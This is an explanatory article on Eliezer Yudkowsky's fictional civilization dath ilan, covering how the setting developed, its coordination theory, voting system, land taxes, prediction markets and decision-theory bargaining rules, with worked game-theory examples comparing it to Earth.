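# Dath ilan: Yudkowsky's fictional civilization as a test of how well societies coordinate

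## What dath ilan is and how it is compared with Earth

Dath ilan is a fictional Earth that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, introduced in 2014 and has revised several times since. Its technology is about as good as ours or slightly worse, but its people, the dath ilani, are much better at solving coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all changed their behaviour together but no one gains by changing alone. About a billion of them live in one world society, called Civilization, under one top-level government, called Governance, with many cities that run their local affairs differently. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes dath ilan as a more practical version of an economist's paradise.

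Much of the detail is whimsical. Homes are movable, most cities go completely dark for 45 minutes each night so that people can see the stars, and an annual holiday is spent rehearsing for an alien invasion. But Yudkowsky means the comparison with Earth seriously. He thinks Earth misses out on large, well-understood benefits, and dath ilan is his picture of a society that gets them. How much readers can learn about Earth from dath ilan depends on what he changed to create it, and his account of those changes has shifted over the years.

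### How the setting grew

On 1 April 2014 Yudkowsky published "My April Fools' Day Confession" on Tumblr. The narrator is an average man from dath ilan who has found himself in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body with a new set of memories. He confesses that none of "his" ideas are original, since they are part of ordinary schooling in dath ilan. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) reproduces a long passage of the post, in which the narrator says he knows timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky developed on Earth, because dath ilan publicized the subject so heavily.

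On 1 April 2021, Yudkowsky again posed as a visitor from a parallel Earth where people coordinate much better, and invited questions on Facebook. Ben Pace reposted most of the exchange on LessWrong, the forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gather. According to LessWrong's *Dath Ilan* (2024), the session added detail to the world and changed some of its backstory.

Most of the later material is glowfic, fiction that two or more authors write as a forum thread, posting in turn for their characters. In *dath ilani sandboxes*, Yudkowsky, who writes glowfic as Iarwain, worked with Alicorn and others to send a dath ilani named Thellim into worlds that other writers had built, including the court of a fantasy king. The longest work, *planecrash*, also called *Project Lawful*, runs to more than a million words. Yudkowsky wrote it with an author who signs as lintamande. Its hero, a dath ilani named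 Keltham, arrives in what the Glowfic Wiki's editors describe as a totalitarian state ruled by a literal Hell, and explains his own world to the people he meets.

Apart from a few short stories set there, nearly everything readers know about dath ilan comes from expatriates. They are ordinary citizens who often don't know why their institutions look as they do. This is convenient for an author who has worked out what a system achieves but not how.

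The versions don't fully agree, and Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* warns that details from early threads may no longer hold. One large addition in the glowfics, absent from the 2014 post, is that Civilization has hidden all its old books and mothballed its old cities, for secret reasons. This also helps the storyteller, because a dath ilani who lands in a badly run country has almost no idea what one is like and has to find out by asking.

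In the other large revision, which concerns the people, Yudkowsky rebuilt dath ilan as his "medianworld". The Alignment Forum's *Medianworld* (2025) defines this as "what the world would be like if the median person were me", with the whole bell curve of personalities shifted to centre on that person. The curve keeps its width, so dath ilani should still differ from one another about as much as Earth people do.

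This reverses the original joke. The man in the 2014 post has good ideas because his society taught them to him. In the revised setting, an average dath ilani raised on Earth would read about causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, and invent timeless decision theory without help. The first version is much more useful to a reader who wants to learn about institutions, because it attributes the ideas to schooling rather than native ability.

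### An average IQ of 143

In the revised setting, the average dath ilani has an IQ of 143 in Earth terms, after an unknown number of generations of "heritage optimization". Governance pursues this through subsidies, which presumably reward some people for having more children.

Psychologists scale IQ so that the mean on Earth is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The typical dath ilani's score of 143 is 43/15, or about 2.87, standard deviations above Earth's mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, roughly 0.21% of people on Earth, or about one in 480, score higher.

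Earth, with some eight billion people, has around 17 million at or above that level. A dath ilan of one billion has 500 million, about thirty times as many in an eighth of the population. This lends some support to the wiki's claim that the dath ilani reached modern technology without first needing a population like ours. The gap is larger at higher scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both worlds, more than a million dath ilani would score above 188, compared with fewer than twenty people on Earth. These numbers are only a calculation from the curve, and no test is reliable for scores that high.

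A rule from animal breeding gives a rough idea of whether subsidies could do this. The gain per generation equals the heritability of the trait multiplied by the amount by which parents, counted once for each child, exceed the population average. Suppose heritability is one half and the subsidies raise that excess to four IQ points. Each generation then gains two points, so a gain of 43 points takes about 22 generations, or roughly six centuries. The inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the programme would have to stay on course for a very long time, through many changes of government. A society would need a good deal of coordination before it could start raising its intelligence this way.

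A LessWrong reader raised a related difficulty with another part of the Facebook session, a social norm against unhappy people having children. The reader said that people would ignore the norm, and that those who respected it would have fewer descendants, so respect for it would disappear from the population. Another reader thought culture could maintain such a norm but found it hard to see how to do so ethically. Subsidies are less vulnerable to the first reader's objection because they pay people to do what the planners want rather than relying on obedience.

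### Adequacy, and a Visitor with questions

Yudkowsky set out the theory behind the comparison in his non-fiction book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls a system inadequate when it leaves large, known benefits unclaimed because no one in it has both the motive and the power to claim them. His main example is the intravenous feeding of babies whose digestion has failed. The standard American formula took all its fat from soybean oil, and babies on it suffered liver and brain damage. In one trial of babies who already had liver damage, 12 of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil died and six needed a liver transplant. Of the 42 who got fish oil, three died and one needed a transplant. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide the fish-oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

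Nobody wanted this outcome. Yudkowsky traces it, and failures like it, to three kinds of cause.

One reason societies fail to coordinate is that the person who makes a decision doesn't benefit from it. For example, a larger trial might have settled the matter, but scientific journals give credit to whoever first suggests an effect, so a researcher who did the expensive work of confirming it would have gained little.

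Another is asymmetric information, where someone knows the truth but cannot prove it to the people who need it. In the textbook case, an honest seller knows a used car is sound and worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a dud will offer only $8,000. Honest sellers therefore leave the market, which makes buyers even warier. Yudkowsky thinks indignation works the same way, because so many people shout that their cause is urgent that someone who really has found dying babies cannot sound any different from the rest.

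The last, and to him the most important, is a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Everybody on the classified-ads site Craigslist might be better off on a rival site with user ratings, but the first seller to move would find no buyers there, and the first buyer would find no sellers. Similarly, university hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals because the best researchers publish there, and those researchers publish there because hiring committees look for such papers.

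Yudkowsky admits that the categories are somewhat arbitrary, and that he fits ordinary cognitive bias into them only by a sleight of hand, counting it as information that the biased person cannot take from others. The categories also overlap a lot in his own cases. They are useful mostly because they stop a reader from settling for "people are stupid" or "people are wicked" before looking at what each person in the system stands to gain.

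He argues for this in a dialogue, "Moloch's Toolbox". Simplicio, a student who has not taken economics, blames cowards and sheep. Cecie, a cynical economist, explains the incentives. A Visitor from a better-run world keeps asking why anyone puts up with this and describes how things work at home. In the Visitor's world, when a scientist reports a suggestive result, two others volunteer to replicate it and may not communicate until both have submitted their findings. The original scientist and the two replicators each have a different funder, and all three funders share the honours.

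The Visitor speaks only of "my world" and "my planet" and never names dath ilan, but strongly resembles a dath ilani, and readers naturally take the Visitor for one. The Visitor mentions prediction markets on policy and "Serious People" who set an example for everyone else. The narrator of the 2014 post also uses "Serious People" for dath ilan's leading figures. The dialogue shares dath ilan's method of letting a puzzled outsider question Earth, but because the Visitor's world is unnamed, it is safer to read it as a companion piece than as a source of facts about the setting.

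### Electric cars, autopilots and tunnels

The best-known illustration of how dath ilan differs from Earth is about transport, and it appears in a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering popular with Yudkowsky's readers. According to the speech, electric cars were slow to spread on Earth because some journeys are 200 miles long and batteries for that range are expensive. A fleet of self-driving cars would solve this by sending long-range cars only to passengers who needed them. Self-driving cars were slow to arrive because streets are full of pedestrians and deer. Closed tunnels would have kept both out, and engineers could then have built good enough autopilots by the early 2000s. But nobody runs ordinary traffic through a city-wide network of tunnels, because petrol engines would fill it with fumes unless the builders paid for very large ventilation systems. Electric cars, autopilots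 and tunnels were therefore each held back by the lack of another.

In dath ilan, children learn about Nash equilibria at age nine, and adults consider it virtuous to work together to get out of a bad one. Once batteries and computers were good enough, they built the whole system in a test city and then everywhere.

A small game illustrates this kind of problem, using made-up payoffs that don't come from Yudkowsky's writing. Suppose a car maker, an autopilot firm and a tunnel company each decide whether to build. Building costs 1. Each builder receives 3 if all three build, and nothing otherwise.

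If all three firms build, each gets 3 − 1 = 2, and a firm that dropped out would get 0. If none build, each gets 0, and a firm that built alone would lose 1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since no firm gains by changing its choice alone, but every firm prefers the first. Which one a society reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. A firm should build only if it thinks the chance that both others will build is above one third. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be at least 58% sure of each. With ten firms under the same rule, it must be nearly 89% sure of each of the other nine.

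The firms can solve this sort of problem by each signing a pledge to build that binds only if all three sign. Signing is safe because a firm doesn't have to build if either of the others refuses to sign, and if all three sign, each gains 2. The Visitor's world has a standard institution for such pledges. The Visitor is surprised that Earth has the same idea in the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and uses it mainly for video games.

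A prisoner's dilemma is harder. In this version of the game, each firm that pays 1 creates benefits worth 2, which all three firms share equally whether or not they paid. The table gives one firm's payoff in each game, depending on what the other two do.

| How many of the other two contribute | Tunnel game: build | Tunnel game: stay out | Prisoner's dilemma: pay | Prisoner's dilemma: keep the money |
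|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |

All three do better if all pay than if none do, 1 against 0. But in every row a firm gains a third by keeping its money. A conditional pledge still helps here if a court will enforce it. Without enforcement each firm has a reason to sign and then cheat. In the tunnel game, by contrast, a firm that believes the others will build wants to build, and a mere announcement might be enough. Yudkowsky draws much the same line in *Inadequate Equilibria*. It doesn't surprise him that people struggle to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with nothing to enforce the deal. What frustrates him is a society that fails to reach a better state which would be stable once it got there. (The dath ilani have a further answer to the prisoner's dilemma in their training in decision theory.)

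The tunnel story fits the tunnel game only if the finished system is worth its price, and the speech contains no estimate of what it would cost to dig roads under a whole city. If tunnels are expensive enough, "nobody builds" is the right answer. Earth has also been getting out of the circle without tunnels, as the speaker half admits by adding "or didn't until recently". Engineers made batteries cheaper and autopilots good enough for ordinary streets. The example therefore shows, at most, that a better-coordinated Earth could have had electric self-driving cars some years sooner.

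### Cleverer people or better incentives

LessWrong readers who discussed the Facebook session raised many objections. Some were about taste, such as the remark that dath ilan was less a world of economists than one where everyone agrees with Yudkowsky. Two others concern whether dath ilan works as a comparison with Earth at all.

One reader argued that intelligence is the wrong thing to change. The reader blamed Earth's troubles mostly on what the blogger Scott Alexander named Moloch, meaning systems of incentives that push everyone towards results nobody likes. Smarter people in the same system would just follow its incentives more effectively. The reader's example was the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, whose staff are blamed for approving a bad drug but get little credit for approving a good one quickly. Smarter officials would catch more errors in applications,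 smarter companies would hide their lies better, and patients would be no better off. The reader added that some things may work today only because officials get tired and police officers forget half the laws.

The reply was that many bad arrangements persist because the public doesn't understand them. A local housing authority could not win support for a policy that makes housing scarcer if the average voter understood supply and demand, and the regulator could not present slow approval as protection if the average patient knew how many deaths it causes. People would still compete, but less often in ways that leave them worse off overall.

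The two games suggest that each side is right about a different kind of problem. In the tunnel game, understanding helps directly, because a firm that sees the better equilibrium and knows that the others have learned to see it too can be far more than 58% sure that they will do their part. That is a good reason to teach the subject to every nine-year-old and not only to economists. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that understands the payoffs sees that it does better by keeping its money, so the objection holds until someone supplies enforcement or a different theory of rational choice.

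In the dialogue, Cecie says that voters could perhaps learn what a Nash equilibrium is, but they wouldn't know whether to trust the person explaining it. The average politician is smarter than the average voter, and voters have learned to discount clever arguments from people who can out-argue them. Raising everyone's IQ by 43 points wouldn't change that gap. But an argument about voting rules or housing supply has a fixed difficulty, and a population with an average IQ of 143 could mostly check it without trusting anyone. So higher intelligence should help most where the facts are public and the reasoning is only moderately hard, and least where one side holds private information, as the drug companies do in the reader's example.

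Another reader complained that Yudkowsky's answers on Facebook described dath ilan's results without explaining how it achieved them. Asked how dath ilan avoids some problem, he would often reply that the dath ilani are good at economics, or that everyone would notice the problem and fix it. The reader wrote that these are hard problems, and that it would have been more honest to say "I have no idea" how dath ilan solved them. A sympathetic commenter replied that it is easier to say what a complex system should produce than how to produce it. For example, the commenter argued, replacing lay juries with expert detectives might well convict more innocent people, even though it sounds like an obvious improvement, because detectives rarely find out for certain who was guilty and so would have no way to unlearn their mistakes. Someone else pointed to planecrash and related stories for further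 detail.

This criticism of the Facebook session seems correct, and it is serious because the flaw in the jury proposal only becomes visible once somebody spells out the mechanism. The criticism applies less to the non-fiction dialogue. When the Visitor suggests publishing hospitals' results, Simplicio objects that doctors will turn away the sickest patients to protect their scores. The Visitor answers that one specialist would predict each patient's chances and be rated on accuracy, a different one would treat the patient and be rated on doing better than the prediction, and a third party would record the outcome. A real hospital could try this, and critics could look for ways to game it. Descriptions of dath ilan are worth taking seriously roughly to the extent that they are this detailed.

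Another problem is that Yudkowsky changed the people and the institutions at the same time, so even a more detailed account could not show which change was responsible if dath ilan works. The dath ilani are brighter than we are and share his temperament, and they also have one government, lessons in game theory, prediction markets and an order of trained guardians called Keepers. The Secular Solstice speaker tells the audience that no single dramatic divergence produced dath ilan and that "Earth could be dath ilan". That might be fair to the version in which education makes the difference, but it is hard to reconcile with the later version, in which the average person is of a kind found once in 480 people on Earth.

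To separate the effects of people and institutions, one would want to see Earth people living under dath ilani institutions, or a whole population of dath ilani living under ours. The glowfics come partway to the second case by putting a single dath ilani in a badly run foreign country. But one person, however clever, cannot shift an equilibrium that depends on everyone's expectations, and in Keltham's case the story's two authors decide what happens.

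## Government, taxes and prediction markets

Most of what readers know about dath ilan's government comes from one passage of *planecrash*, in which Keltham remembers how adults explained it to him and other children. The adults asked them to imagine educated people starting from nothing on a grassy plain, and to work out which institutions those people would agree to set up. The children could then compare the real Governance with the imagined version, and if the real one was much worse, it would be worth replacing.

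Keltham describes the voting system in most detail. Cities in dath ilan have tried both direct democracy and electing leaders. Both can work with fifty people but fail with ten thousand, however clever the rules. He thinks the main problem is limited attention, since ten thousand people can't each study every question or get to know the strangers who want to lead them. They rely instead on experts who are also strangers, and they stop feeling in control because they no longer are. Governance therefore requires that each voter know who holds their vote and be able to talk to that person.

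### From one voter to nine Legislators

Voters must be at least thirteen or have passed a competence test earlier. Each voter gives their vote to a Delegate, who needs at least 50 votes to take part in the next layer. Each vote beyond 200 adds less influence than the one before. Delegates pass their votes to an Elector, a well-paid professional who represents 4,000 to 25,000 voters through 50 to 200 Delegates. Electors choose Representatives, who each represent 300,000 to 3 million voters. The nine candidates with the most votes behind them at that point become the Nine Legislators.

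The table shows the levels a vote passes through if there are a billion voters, with 100 voters per Delegate, 100 Delegates per Elector and 100 Electors per Representative.

| Layer | Voters behind each | Number of people in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Electors | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Representatives | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Legislators | about 111 million | 9 |

The population of a billion includes children, so the true numbers would be a bit lower. Another dath ilan story has 324 Representatives, or about 3.1 million people each, close to the top of Keltham's range.

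The workload looks manageable. A Delegate who gives each voter an hour a year works 100 hours, which a keen amateur could do. An Elector who gives each Delegate ten hours a year works 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

Indirect elections can badly distort what voters want. If each layer chose the next by majority vote in fixed districts, a faction would need only about half the voters in half the districts, and each further layer would halve that share again. After four layers and a final vote among nine Legislators, about 3.5% of the voters, spread in the right places, could outvote everyone else. Dath ilan mostly avoids this because it has no districts. Voters who disagree with a Delegate can take their votes elsewhere, so a ninth of the population can choose its own Delegates, Electors and Representatives and end up with roughly one Legislator.

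Each voter lists three names in order of preference. While the first choice has too few votes to qualify, the vote counts for the second, so people can back a newcomer without wasting their vote.

Voters can remove a name from the list at once, which lets them punish a Delegate who has betrayed them, but they must wait 60 days to add a name or change the order. The wait discourages voters from threatening a Delegate over each day's decision, because a voter who carries out the threat can't undo it for two months. It also stops a charismatic leader from taking over the government in a day, unless that leader is already second on millions of lists and enough voters remove their first choices together.

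Anyone who has served in one of these layers is barred from the other branches of Governance and from the layer directly above. For example, a Delegate can never become an Elector but may become a Representative. Without this rule, Electors could reward obedient Delegates with promotion, and Delegates would work for the people above them instead of their voters. But the rule also excludes the people who know most about an Elector's job.

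Under the last rule, a Legislator's voting power grows in proportion to the votes behind them until it reaches twice the median, and more slowly after that. Suppose one Legislator has 520 million votes and the other eight have 60 million each. Without this rule, the first could pass anything alone. Keltham gives no formula, but if power above the threshold grew with the square root of the votes, the first would have 34% of the total voting power and would need at least two colleagues to pass anything.

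But a party could get around the limit. If the same 520 million voters split equally among four allied candidates, and the other 480 million split equally among the candidates who win the remaining five seats, nobody would exceed twice the median and the party would keep its 52%. So the rule works against a dominant politician, but dath ilan has to rely on something else, perhaps its people's dislike of political careers, to prevent a dominant party.

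### An experiment on delegated votes

On Earth, systems that let people vote directly or hand their vote to someone else are called liquid democracy. Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues tested it in two experiments in *Liquid Democracy* (2022). In the laboratory, they put participants in groups of five with one expert, or fifteen with three. Everyone wanted their group to choose the right answer, and each person got a hint that might be wrong, though experts got the most reliable ones. Participants could vote or delegate to an expert, and in a comparison treatment they could vote or abstain. The second experiment, run online, used a visual task in which people were less sure how reliable anyone was.

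In both experiments, people delegated more often than they should have, and more often than people in the other treatment abstained. Their groups did worse than groups in which everybody voted.

Delegating votes to experts can make a group less accurate even when the experts are better judges. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time and twelve other people 60% of the time, all independently. If all fifteen vote, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If the twelve divide their votes equally among the experts, the figure falls to 78%, because the group no longer uses the twelve people's own judgments.

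If the twelve instead know nothing and are right only half the time, the majority of fifteen is right about 63% of the time, and delegating raises this to 78%. Keltham complains that in a direct democracy, voters faced with a whole polity's business are close to this case. The experiments are therefore evidence against delegating questions that voters already understand, and dath ilani, who are schooled in economics, presumably understand many. The experiments are less relevant to a Delegate's other job, hearing what voters want.

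### One name for every decision

The Legislators appoint the Chief Executive, some key officers and the five judges of the highest court. Below them, Governance follows a doctrine that Keltham calls Sole Accountability. Every project, rule and decision must have one person who answers for it, and that person's manager is the one person responsible for checking their work.

Earth's governments often deal with a dangerous power by giving it to a committee or surrounding it with procedures. Keltham thinks this makes things worse, because nobody can then tell who made the decision. His alternative is to give the power to one person, log every important use of it and have someone review the log. He would rather tell officials what result to achieve than write rules about each step. (One exception to the chain of command is a Keeper who can stop politicians from dismissing the head of the military.)

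The doctrine also covers laws. A Legislator must read each worldwide regulation aloud, which means accepting the blame if it goes wrong. When that Legislator retires, another must read the regulation aloud and take it over, or it lapses. Many Legislators never introduce a new regulation and instead spend their time repairing old ones. Anyone who wants to add one is expected to say what to repeal to make room for it.

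Reading aloud is a weak limit on the length of the law. At 150 words a minute, a Legislator could read 72,000 words in an eight-hour day, so nine of them could keep a very large code in force with a few weeks of reading. The personal blame probably matters more, since few politicians would want to put their name to a predecessor's obscure rule without knowing what it does.

Blame can also make people too cautious, as it has at the US Food and Drug Administration. Sole Accountability helps there only if the reviewer counts deaths from slow approval as well as deaths from unsafe drugs. That is a reason for dath ilan to judge officials on final outcomes, but doing so makes the choice of outcome very important.

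### Land rent and houses that move

Dath ilan has no income tax. It taxes the value of land, along with positional goods, status goods and marketing.

The children's lesson justifies the land tax with a story about Elzbeth, a woman who owns all the land in the world. As a small boy, Keltham thought this was fine if she had acquired it through voluntary trades. An adult pointed out that children born later would own nothing, and would get nothing in return for respecting her property. Ownership is useful because people who farm or build need to keep the results, but no one made the land itself. So people in dath ilan rent land at its unimproved price, set by competitive bidding, and everyone is born with a share in the proceeds.

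Keltham immediately demanded his share in cash. He learned that Governance spends it on things it must do for everyone, such as overseeing the police, running elections and freezing the dead for possible revival. Some of it pays for Quiet Cities, where the 5% of people who can't be happy in Civilization can live. These costs use up the land rent and all of Governance's other revenue, and donors pay for extras. Keltham asked to see the accounts, received an illustrated children's version, and read 22 pages before he got bored.

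Economists like land taxes because they don't discourage anything useful. Suppose a customer would pay 100 for a job that a worker would do for 80. A 30% income tax would leave the worker with 70, so they would turn the job down and a gain of 20 would be lost. A land tax avoids this loss because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

The usual argument for taxing status goods is different. If two neighbours each buy an expensive watch to outrank the other, both spend money and neither moves up. A tax that makes both spend less does them little harm. Much marketing is similar, as when two soft-drink companies advertise against each other. But some advertisements tell people about products they want, and somebody has to decide which watches are for showing off, which is much harder than defining land.

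Even taxing land is difficult in practice, because buyers normally pay one price for a plot and the house on it. Yudkowsky's non-fiction essay *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities*, written around 2016 when the start-up investor Y Combinator asked for ideas about new cities, proposes separating the two. Factories would build large, comfortable houses to fit the city's standard foundations, of which there would be at most three types, and vehicles would move the houses between them. The city would rent out the foundations, so the rent would be almost purely for location and could pay for public services. Yudkowsky was then paying $2,500 a month for a small flat in Berkeley, mostly for the land under it, and thought this was probably more than his income taxes. He regarded the two payments as two large taxes and thought one would be enough.

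Movable houses also make it cheaper to leave a badly run city. Yudkowsky writes that it matters to anyone exploiting a population whether 2% or 20% of the victims would leave. Suppose a city charges every household the same amount, and raises that charge by 10% without improving anything. Its revenue rises by nearly 8% if 2% of households leave, but falls by 12% if 20% leave. The increase loses the city money if more than about 9% leave.

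Yudkowsky admitted that a family that takes its house to a new place would still lose its neighbours and perhaps its school. He also warned that one government might own all the foundations, or that someone might patent the connectors and raise the fees once the city had grown rich. The plan would need a new site with roads strong enough to carry houses, and he thought it nearly certain that nobody would build such a city.

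Moving is cheap in dath ilan, which helps cities experiment, because people who dislike an experiment can leave. The story *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity* describes a region called Crashland, where inventors fly untested aircraft. Elsewhere, nearly everyone wants to keep amateur pilots from flying over their homes, so the population jointly rents the air rights from Governance. A faction that wanted different rules could in principle outbid the rest. The corporation that runs Crashland contracted for an exception and sells time slots to inventors. This is an elegant way to let a minority have its own rules, although bidding gives more say to people with more money.

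### Rehearsing the overthrow of the government

People can move between cities, but all the cities are under Governance. As a safeguard, dath ilan holds an annual holiday called the Oops It's Time To Overthrow The Government Festival. In some years, citizens practise defeating a corrupt military. In others, the soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and people must set up a working government by the end of the day without trusting the Network or any existing politician. Civilization spends more on making sure it could defeat its own military, including these rehearsals, than on the military itself.

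The purpose is to make revolt cheap, so that Governance can't get away with much. Dath ilani put the cost of a revolt at about 5% of a year's output, or about twenty days' income for everybody. If bad government wasted 1% of output every year, a successful revolt would pay for itself in five years. A government that knows this has a reason to keep its abuses well below the level that would provoke a revolt.

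A revolt is like the tunnel game, because joining is safe only if nearly everyone else joins too. Keltham says that under a tyranny, dath ilani would wait for an obvious date, such as an eclipse or the end of the year, and then revolt together. Practicing every year gives people reason to expect this of each other.

The festival doesn't tell citizens when a government has become bad enough to overthrow. If half the population thinks it has and the other half disagrees, their training prepares both sides for a civil war. The festival is safest in a society that already agrees about most things, as a population modeled on Yudkowsky's temperament might.

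### Markets in the effects of policy

The Legislators are supposed to settle what Civilization wants, and prediction markets are used to estimate which policies would achieve it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays 100 sells for 70, traders as a group consider the event about 70% likely. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of labour on Earth under the name futarchy, in which voters decide how to measure national welfare and the government adopts a policy only if market prices indicate that it would raise that measure.

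In the aviation story, a small prediction market supplies a probability, but one named person, the captain, makes the decision. An airliner loses all its radio links, and the crew opens a market among the passengers. The market probability of sabotage by a master criminal starts at 25% and rises to 70% when the two emergency radios can pick up each other but nothing from land. The captain asks for the reasons behind the price, and a steward reports what the experienced bettors think. One passenger then proposes drilling through the cabin wall to use the hull as an aerial. The captain refuses because the plane seems on course for a safe landing and confirming the sabotage isn't worth the danger.

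To forecast the results of a policy, traders need two conditional markets. In the first, contracts pay out as usual if the government adopts the policy, and everyone gets their money back if it doesn't. The second does the reverse, refunding everyone if the government adopts the policy. The difference between the two prices can be a badly wrong estimate of the policy's effect, even if every trader is well informed and honest.

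Suppose legislators are considering a training scheme, and a contract pays 100 if unemployment is below 5% next year. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a strong economy, the chance of low unemployment is 80% without the scheme and 75% with it. In a weak economy, it is 40% without the scheme and 35% with it. The scheme therefore lowers the chance of low unemployment by five percentage points in either case. But legislators find it easier to afford in good times, so they adopt it 80% of the time if the economy is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak.

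If traders learn that the scheme has passed, they should think the economy is 80% likely to be strong. The correct price in the first market is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67. In the second it is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. The scheme therefore appears to help by 19 points. The traders have correctly priced what the world will probably be like if it passes, but that depends mostly on the economy rather than the scheme. Test cities have a related weakness, since the people who move to one to try a rule are likely to be those it suits.

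The blogger Dynomight pressed this objection in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) and argued that the dependable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose the government in the example tosses a coin in one case out of twenty, and contracts count only in those cases. The coin is no more likely to come up for the scheme when the economy is strong, so the prices become 55 and 60, which reflects the true loss of five points. But traders get their money back nineteen times out of twenty, so they have little reason to do expensive research unless the government adds a large subsidy. Few people would also accept a coin toss to decide whether to go to war.

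Hanson considers the bias a smaller problem and would reduce it by giving traders the information decision-makers have. Officials could trade or publish what they know, then decide at a time announced in advance. If everyone in the example already knew the economy was strong, the prices would be 75 and 80, and the harm would again be clear. This works as long as officials have no important information that traders lack when the decision is made.

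The aviation story acknowledges the problem in a passage about memory-training books. It mentions conditional markets on whether a reader would have done better with a different book, as a check on whether the plain statistics are "just a non-causal correlation". But if people choose their own books, the market prices can also reflect a non-causal correlation, and the story gives no procedure for preventing this.

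Dath ilan's courts could use the random remedy more easily. Keltham says the lower courts are prediction markets on the highest one, but he doesn't explain the details. In a natural version, traders would bet on how the five judges would rule, a lottery would send a few cases to the judges, and the market price would decide the rest. Because the lottery ignores the merits, the prices would be unbiased forecasts for every case.

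Earth now has large prediction markets, but little of the money in them is bet on policy. In late 2025, *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions. Sport made up 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two leading sites, and people had bet $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Dath ilan pays for its policy markets out of public revenue, and these figures suggest it would have to, because people bet on what they enjoy following.

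A market price also comes without the traders' reasons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, argues that nobody can tell whether a trader is acting on inside information or on the mood of social media, and that the price need not equal the traders' average belief. The airline captain asks the bettors, who are sitting a few rows away, but an official who must justify following a market with millions of traders can't do that so easily.

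One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How would you build Dath Ilan on earth* argues that economics depends on power, so people who already hold power would manipulate prediction markets or ignore them. Dath ilan leaves much power outside the market. Somebody chooses the question and its wording, and somebody else may reject the answer as too strange. Governance identifies both people, which makes abuse easier to spot, but only if their reviewers are independent.

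The aviation story ends with an attack on the markets. The criminals had cut off contact with the plane because it carried the physicists who had supposedly verified a room-temperature superconductor. While the physicists were out of reach, false messages from their accounts confirmed the discovery, and prices moved across the whole economy. Dozens of conspirators could each take a profit small enough to go unnoticed. Governance halted all nonessential trading on the planet, but the disruption was too large to reverse completely.

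## How dath ilani divide gains and answer threats

Dath ilani learn decision theory at school, and their institutions depend on nearly everyone knowing it. *David Udell's Shortform* reproduces more of the *planecrash* lesson about people starting from nothing on a grassy plain. The children must assume that everyone on the plain already understands decision theory and the prisoner's dilemma, because the question isn't which government people would invent "if we were stupid".

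Dath ilani learn something close to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares as a successor to timeless decision theory. People who follow it choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, while those who follow causal decision theory consider only what an action will cause. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, but they can lead to different ones when somebody has predicted your choice and acted on the prediction.

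In Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish traveller is dying in the desert without a wallet. A driver who can tell whether people are lying offers a lift to the city for $10, payable on arrival. Once the traveller is safe in the city, paying would only lose them $10. A traveller who follows causal decision theory therefore won't pay, knows this in advance, and can't honestly promise to, so the driver leaves without them. A traveller who follows functional decision theory sees that the driver's prediction and the later choice come from the same reasoning. Paying is the choice that gets a lift, so this traveller is rescued and pays on arrival.

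The driver doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1 million and the driver guesses right 51% of the time. Someone who would pay gets a lift 51% of the time, worth about $510,000, while someone who wouldn't pay gets one 49% of the time, worth $490,000.

A traveller who follows causal decision theory could also get the lift by signing an enforceable contract in the desert. Functional decision theory makes the contract unnecessary, but only if the driver has some insight into how the traveller thinks, and strangers on Earth seldom have much.

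Common schooling could help with this, and it gives the dath ilani an answer to the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with three firms, each firm does better by keeping its money, whatever the other two do. But suppose a firm thinks the other two might reason exactly as it does and so make the same choice. If they do, paying moves all three from 0 to 1. If they don't, paying costs the firm 1/3. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that they reason alike is above one in four. Teaching every child in a country the same theory might well raise the chance above that, although a shared curriculum doesn't prove that a rival has absorbed the theory.

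### Twelve jellychips

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a prize, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Bargaining over a used car can work much the same way. *Ultimatum game*, an article that sets out Yudkowsky's analysis, describes a town with one seller, who values a car at $5,000, and one buyer, who values it at $8,000. A sale creates $3,000 of benefit, and a buyer who won't go above $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of it.

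A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 out of $10, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. If the responder instead rejects everything below half, a one-cent disagreement about what is fair might leave both people with nothing.

In *planecrash*, older children teach younger ones a rule between these extremes, using 12 jellychips. Suppose 6 each would be fair, but the proposer wants to keep 7 and give you 5. The rule is to accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 chips, which is less than a fair split would give. If the proposer wants 8, you accept with a probability a little further below 6/8.

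In general, if the proposer's fair share is F and the proposer demands D, you accept with a probability just below F/D, so the proposer gets just under F on average. You get an average of about 5 × 6/7 = 4.3 chips from a 7:5 proposal and about 3 from an 8:4 proposal, while always refusing would get you nothing.

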